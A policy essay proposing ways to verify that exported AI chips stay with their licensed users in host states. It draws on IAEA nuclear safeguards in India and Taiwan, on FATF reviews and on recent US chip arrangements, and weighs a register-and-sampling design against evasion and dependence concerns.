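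Chip inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because rapid growth in computing power makes old chips matter less every year. Plutonium from the 1960s can still go into a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to account for decades of production. If the world's computing power doubled annually, chips made after a treaty took effect would provide at least seven-eighths of it within three years. A register that covered only new chips could therefore become useful quickly, even if nobody ever traced the ones already sold.

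### Secrecy

Data centres hold model weights, customer data and sometimes military work, and an attacker could use a register of their locations to choose targets. Governments will hesitate to share this information with an inspectorate that employs their rivals' citizens. The OPCW has managed a similar problem through strict confidentiality rules. In 2017, members classified half the documents they sent it and 73% of the pages. The OPCW has also left one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons unnamed in its public reports.

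Similar rules could protect a chip register, and counting chips reveals much less than monitoring what runs on them. But governments would see most of the evidence and the public would see little of it. The OPCW, for example, publishes the number of chemical discrepancies each year, but not which countries were involved or how much of each chemical was missing.

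## Checks that states outside a treaty have accepted

IAEA inspectors work in India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT, and in Taiwan, which left the agency in 1971. These governments let the inspectors in because they wanted foreign reactors, fuel or protection. Any outside check on AI chips will probably have to start from a similar bargain.

### Safeguards on single reactors

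Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected only items that a government had placed under its safeguards, usually because the foreign supplier insisted. It still uses such "item-specific" agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan. Each one covers a particular reactor, fuel shipment or piece of equipment, and inspectors check that nobody uses it for a military purpose. They have no general right to look elsewhere in the country.

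In Pakistan, the IAEA inspects power reactors that Canada and China supplied, but not the enrichment plant at Kahuta or the reactors at Khushab, which serve the weapons programme. In Israel, it inspects a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq, but not the reactor at Dimona, where Israel is widely believed to have made plutonium for weapons. According to a United Nations background paper (2025), the IAEA's members asked in 1988 for a study of safeguards in the Middle East, pending Israel's acceptance of inspections at all its nuclear facilities. Israel has still not accepted such inspections.

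The IAEA words its yearly findings to reflect these limits. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it drew this conclusion only about items "to which safeguards had been applied". This narrower finding can be correct even if the same government is making nuclear weapons at sites without safeguards.

### What India accepted, and for what

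India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then lost access to most foreign nuclear supplies. In July 2005 it reached an understanding with the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Bush promised to persuade Congress to change US law and allies to make an exception for India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, place the civilian ones under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol.

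The resulting agreement took effect on 11 May 2009. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India put a facility on the list for inspection "on the basis of its sole determination", and nobody else can add one. But the agreement also covers any fuel or equipment that India imports on condition of safeguards, wherever India takes it. India must report these imports within four weeks of their arrival. Safeguards then extend to any plutonium that India makes with the imports, and to any building while it holds such material.

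The number of routine IAEA inspections depends on how much nuclear material a reactor holds, uses or could produce. This is measured in "effective kilograms", which weight material by its usefulness for weapons, so a kilogram of plutonium counts as one. The IAEA makes no routine inspections at a reactor with one effective kilogram or less. It can make up to five a year at a reactor with 22, and has access at all times to a reactor with more than 60. It can also make special inspections if a report or an unforeseen event calls for them.

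Outsiders learn little from these visits. The IAEA may publish a summary list of the safeguarded items if its board agrees, but publishing anything more also requires the consent of the states concerned. The IAEA has published additions to India's list since November 2009, so anyone can see which Indian plants the agency inspects.

India's original plan left out its weapons facilities, its fast breeder reactors and 8 of its 22 power reactors. According to the text published by Outlook India, the military programme grew out of research on nuclear power, and the two were still intertwined. Data centres pose the same problem because AI chips also have both civilian and military uses.

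Critics of the deal feared that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. Inspectors at the listed reactors could not detect this, because none of the imported fuel would be missing. A host state could likewise run its civilian work on inspected Nvidia chips and keep Chinese chips for its army.

In the preamble to its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, India calls access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" for accepting safeguards and reserves the right to take "corrective measures" if supplies fail. The preamble does not define these measures. However, safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work, so India cannot take a reactor off the list on its own if relations worsen.

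### Taiwan's shared inventory

American officials made the first nuclear inspections in Taiwan, under a 1955 agreement between the two governments. The IAEA took over under a three-way agreement in 1964, and its board approved a new version in February 1971, months before Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations. The inspections continued after Taiwan left the agency. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025), Taiwan accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters in 1998, and it now has routine and unannounced inspections.

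Taiwan's legal status has never been settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taiwan* calls it a member of the NPT, though official counts leave it out. A 2025 IAEA report on safeguards agreements mentions "Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The three parties organised inspections without resolving the question.

The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out a procedure that would suit AI chips well:

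1. When American nuclear goods arrive in Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks. They describe the goods and give the dates of shipment and receipt, the sender and the recipient.
2. The IAEA tells both governments within 30 days whether it has added the goods to its inventory.
3. Taiwan may not use anything on the inventory for a military purpose. Before it moves listed material or equipment to a new facility, the IAEA has to accept that facility.
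4. Goods can go to a third country only if acceptable safeguards will apply there.
5. The IAEA sends both governments a copy of the inventory every year.

Malaysia's trade minister had to ask the US government who was importing Nvidia's chips. Under an agreement like this one, the Malaysian government would have co-signed a notice for every shipment.

The United States also agreed to suspend its own right to inspect the goods while they were on the IAEA's inventory. If the IAEA can no longer check an item, it removes the item from the inventory, the United States regains its right to inspect it, and the agency may give the United States the information it has. If a government breaks the agreement and fails to correct the breach, the IAEA's board can suspend assistance or call for the return of materials and equipment.

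### Taiwan's secret work

Taiwan tried to get around this system. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a country can separate by a chemical process called reprocessing and use in a bomb. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) collects declassified documents showing that the head of IAEA safeguards found signs of secret reprocessing work at a Taiwanese research institute in 1976. American diplomats protested, and Taiwan promised to stop all such activity.

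In early 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found more suspicious work at the institute. In 1978 another American team saw signs of secret uranium enrichment. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, gives the IAEA much of the credit for uncovering the work of the 1970s. Taiwan had volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency took steps to inspect all of Taiwan's nuclear sites, installed extra cameras at the research reactor and examined the irradiated fuel.

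The next discovery depended on an informant. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family while on holiday. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), relaying a New York Times report, identified him as the source who told the US government about a secret plant that could have produced plutonium. US officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. The United States made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the research reactor.

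Taiwan's case is good evidence that inspectors can find violations outside the treaty system, though they may need insiders to tell them where to look. It is weaker evidence that other states would respond the same way, because Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence. Its premier complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Burr notes that the United States could not change the direction of India's or Pakistan's nuclear work. Malaysia needs American chips but does not depend on American protection to survive.

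### Reviewing a country's laws and institutions

Some international bodies examine a government's laws and institutions but not particular goods. The most demanding is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards are not a treaty, but FATF and its regional partner bodies together cover more than 200 countries and territories.

A team of officials from other governments studies the country's laws, then visits, usually for about two weeks, to interview regulators, police, prosecutors and banks. Its published report grades the country's laws and powers against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It separately rates how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low" effectiveness. A country can therefore get a good grade for a statute even if it is rated poorly for failing to prosecute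 anyone under it.

The FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Pakistan was on the less severe list, the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, and the UAE was on it from 2022 to 2024. Banks tend to be more cautious about customers in listed countries, which gives governments a strong reason to get off the list. Pakistan had to complete 34 agreed actions, and FATF officials visited to confirm the changes before taking Pakistan off the list.

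A similar review of chip licensing would show whether the law is in place and, in part, whether officials apply it properly. Reviewers could ask how many permits the ministry had refused, how often its officers visited data centres and which violations it had prosecuted. But the government would supply most of the figures and choose many of the examples. The reviewers would not count chips, so they could not establish whether the chips stayed with the licensed users. Countries also go years between full FATF evaluations, and US chip rules can change several times in that period.

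Reporting under Resolution 1540 provides much less evidence. States describe their controls to a Security Council committee, whose experts use these reports and public sources to fill in a standard table with several hundred entries. The table can show that a country has a penalty for unlicensed exports, but not whether any court has imposed it. The committee does not test the laws or inspect companies, and its representatives visit a country only by invitation.

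In 2013 Croatia and Poland voluntarily reviewed each other's implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540, with officials from each country visiting the other. Two countries that license AI chip exports could do the same without anyone else's approval.

Taiwan is not a UN member, so it has no regular place in the 1540 process, but the FATF's partner body for Asia and the Pacific evaluates it under the name "Chinese Taipei". A chip review with similarly flexible membership could include Taiwan too.

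### The existing agreements on chips

The United States has made several chip arrangements with host states since 2024. Most include security promises, but few give anyone a public right to inspect.

| Arrangement | What someone may check | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approvals for the UAE | Whether approved companies meet security and reporting conditions | BIS | The approved companies, but not the detailed conditions |
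| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement | The companies' security and their checks on customers | Mainly the companies, which give assurances to both governments | Summaries |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Nothing specific | No inspector | The text |
| Pax Silica | Nothing specific | No inspector | The declaration |
| US–Singapore mechanism | Still under discussion | Probably BIS, with Singapore's consent | Ministers' statements |

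The UAE committed in May 2025 to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, including protections against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42, the Emirati AI company, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department has not published those requirements in full, so someone in a neighbouring country cannot tell whether BIS may visit unannounced or has to rely on G42's reports.

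G42 had already given other assurances. When Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in the company in 2024, the two signed what they described as a binding agreement on the secure use of AI, developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 says it also keeps controlled American technology in a separate "regulated technology environment" with its own security rules. These measures may be strict, but the full agreement does not appear to be public. Microsoft, which helps to assure G42's conduct, also has money invested in the company.

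BIS has more leverage over G42 than over most approved recipients because G42's approval is temporary. BIS could make renewal depend on a satisfactory inspection, though the published terms don't require it to.

Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 in which it agreed, in broad terms, to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. Malaysia's current law does much less than this. The agreement's export-control provisions do not establish inspections or a shared register of chips, and signature alone does not bring the agreement into force.

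Malaysia may comply in practice anyway. After BIS blacklisted several companies in the region, the government said it would tell data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. An outsider would find it much easier to check whether a named company had left a building than whether Malaysia had "aligned" its policy.

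Pax Silica is a US-led group, launched in December 2025, that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Singapore, Israel, the UAE and India have joined, several of which are outside the older treaties or arrangements. Its declaration is a political commitment to work together and protect sensitive technology. The group has no inspectors or shared control list of its own. It could be useful for negotiating checks, but membership is not evidence that any have been carried out.

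Singapore has offered the most direct access. The day after the United States announced its November 2026 rule, Prime Minister Wong said his government could facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore, The Straits Times reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He cited BIS's June 2025 check on Megaspeed as a precedent.

The two governments then agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for Singapore's access to American technology. The ministry's statement, quoted in CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, covers industry briefings, clear rules and continued communication, but not a right of entry, a deadline for visits or what happens if a company refuses. Until the governments publish a text, the mechanism amounts to an offer to allow checks case by case.

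### A design for one host state

These precedents contain most of the parts that a stronger arrangement would need. Suppose a host state outside every supplier arrangement signs an agreement with the United States that has five elements:

1. **An import register.** Whoever imports a controlled chip reports its serial number, owner and location within two weeks of arrival, and reports any later sale or move.
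2. **Supplier sales data.** Chip and server makers send the serial numbers of everything they ship to the host to an independent reviewer whom both governments have approved.
3. **Open licence files.** The reviewer reads a random sample of the host's export-licence decisions, including refusals.
4. **Random site checks.** The reviewer draws serial numbers from the suppliers' list and can visit the declared locations within 48 hours.
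5. **Loss of supply.** If a company or the host refuses a visit, new deliveries stop until the visit takes place.

In the first year, suppliers report shipping 20,000 chips to the host, but importers register 19,500. The reviewer finds that 450 of the other 500 are still in transit and nobody can explain the remaining 50. The host has also licensed 1,000 chips for export, and 90 have failed and been sent for disposal. The reviewer therefore expects to find 18,460 chips in the country, including the unexplained 50. Site checks on a random sample show whether the other entries are true.

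The licence files let the reviewer check officials' decisions. If officials decide 400 applications in a year and get 20 wrong, a reviewer who reads 60 at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which will be hard if the applicant's papers are false but convincing.

The number of visits could depend on the size of the data centre, just as in India it depends on the amount of nuclear material. A small university cluster might get a visit only when its serial numbers came up in the draw, while a site with 50,000 chips could have inspectors every month. Avellar and Grunewald mention that one of the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly impersonated an assistant from the site's law firm, so inspectors should also check the identity of everyone who meets them.

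### Testing the design

If a customs officer takes a bribe to delete 500 chips from the host's register after a company smuggles them to China, a sample drawn from that register will never include them. The suppliers' list will still contain them. A reviewer who draws 300 serial numbers from that list should get about eight of the missing chips, and the chance of getting none is less than 0.1%.

A cleverer official would license the export of the 500 chips to a shell company abroad. The chips would then leave the list lawfully, and a reviewer who sampled 60 of the 400 files would have only a 15% chance of picking that one. The reviewer should therefore read every large export licence and ask the destination country to confirm that the goods arrived. Taiwan's nuclear agreement went further and required acceptable safeguards at the destination.

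A supplier may withhold records, a problem Singapore has already had with Super Micro in the Megaspeed case. If a supplier ships 20,000 chips but reports only 17,000, and the importers leave out the same 3,000, the two lists will match and the reviewer will not look for the missing chips.

The host could have customs officers hold any controlled server missing from the suppliers' list, so that suppliers that don't report would lose sales. This would help only with goods that enter the country. Wong said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were for use there.

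For the rest, the United States would have to compel suppliers to report. To protect commercial secrets, the independent reviewer could keep the suppliers' list and tell the host only about discrepancies. If Washington withheld the list from the reviewer, this part of the design would fail.

When a state owns the buyer or has an interest in it, the state's register is little more reliable than the buyer's own word, because the officials who run the register and decide on licences work for that state. The chairman of G42, for example, is the UAE's national security adviser. In such cases, the reviewer has to rely on the suppliers' data and on visits.

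The IAEA inspects power reactors that the Indian government owns, which suggests that state ownership need not prevent inspections. Who chooses the buildings to be inspected matters more than who owns them. If the host could choose, as India does when it lists a facility, it could put sensitive work in a building it never offered for inspection. The chip agreement should follow India's rule for imported fuel, which keeps every supplied item subject to checks wherever it goes. If the host closed a building on security grounds, the reviewer would count the chips there as unverified and deliveries would stop.

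Stopping deliveries would not recover the chips that the state already had. A rich government might buy 100,000 chips, cooperate for a year and then refuse further checks. Phased deliveries would reduce this risk, since the state would have to pass one round of checks before it received the next batch.

### Is this verification or dependence?

The obvious complaint is that such a system measures only how badly the host needs American chips. Washington would write the rules, control the key data and decide the punishment. Chen argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone over high-end chips, even at the expense of allies and partners. Asked about the new curbs in November 2026, Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply". CIMB, a Malaysian bank, had estimated that in its worst case the curbs could take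 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027.

Suppliers can also cut deliveries before anyone has found a violation. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes stalled shipments after the November rule and cites reports that Nvidia and others had paused or reduced sales there. Singapore's government calls those reports unconfirmed. A host facing such cuts may accept an unfair finding rather than risk losing more supply by challenging it.

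A state's reason for admitting inspectors does not affect the quality of their findings. India accepted safeguards to get fuel, but that does not make the IAEA's measurements at its reactors less accurate. If a reviewer draws a serial number at random, goes to the rack and gets a valid reply from the chip, the result does not depend on the host's word, so the check is verification in the ordinary sense even if the host agreed to the visit under pressure.

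The complaint is stronger when made about the supplier state that judges compliance, because that state has its own interests and may overlook violations by a useful partner. From 1985, US law barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this while they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of its weapons programme. They stopped in 1990, the year after the Soviet withdrawal. A neighbour of the UAE might reasonably expect Washington to be similarly lenient with G42.

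Having a third party carry out the checks would answer part of this objection. The United States did this in Taiwan when it suspended its own inspection rights in favour of the IAEA's. No equivalent agency exists for chips, but the two governments could jointly appoint a reviewer, set the penalty for a refused visit in advance and let other states read the findings. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that checks developed for export controls could later serve an international agreement. That would be easier if other bodies besides BIS knew how to run them.

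The host would be just as dependent under an independent reviewer, and the arrangement would weaken as soon as the host had another source of chips. If Huawei could offer Malaysia enough comparable processors, the Malaysian government could refuse a visit and lose little.
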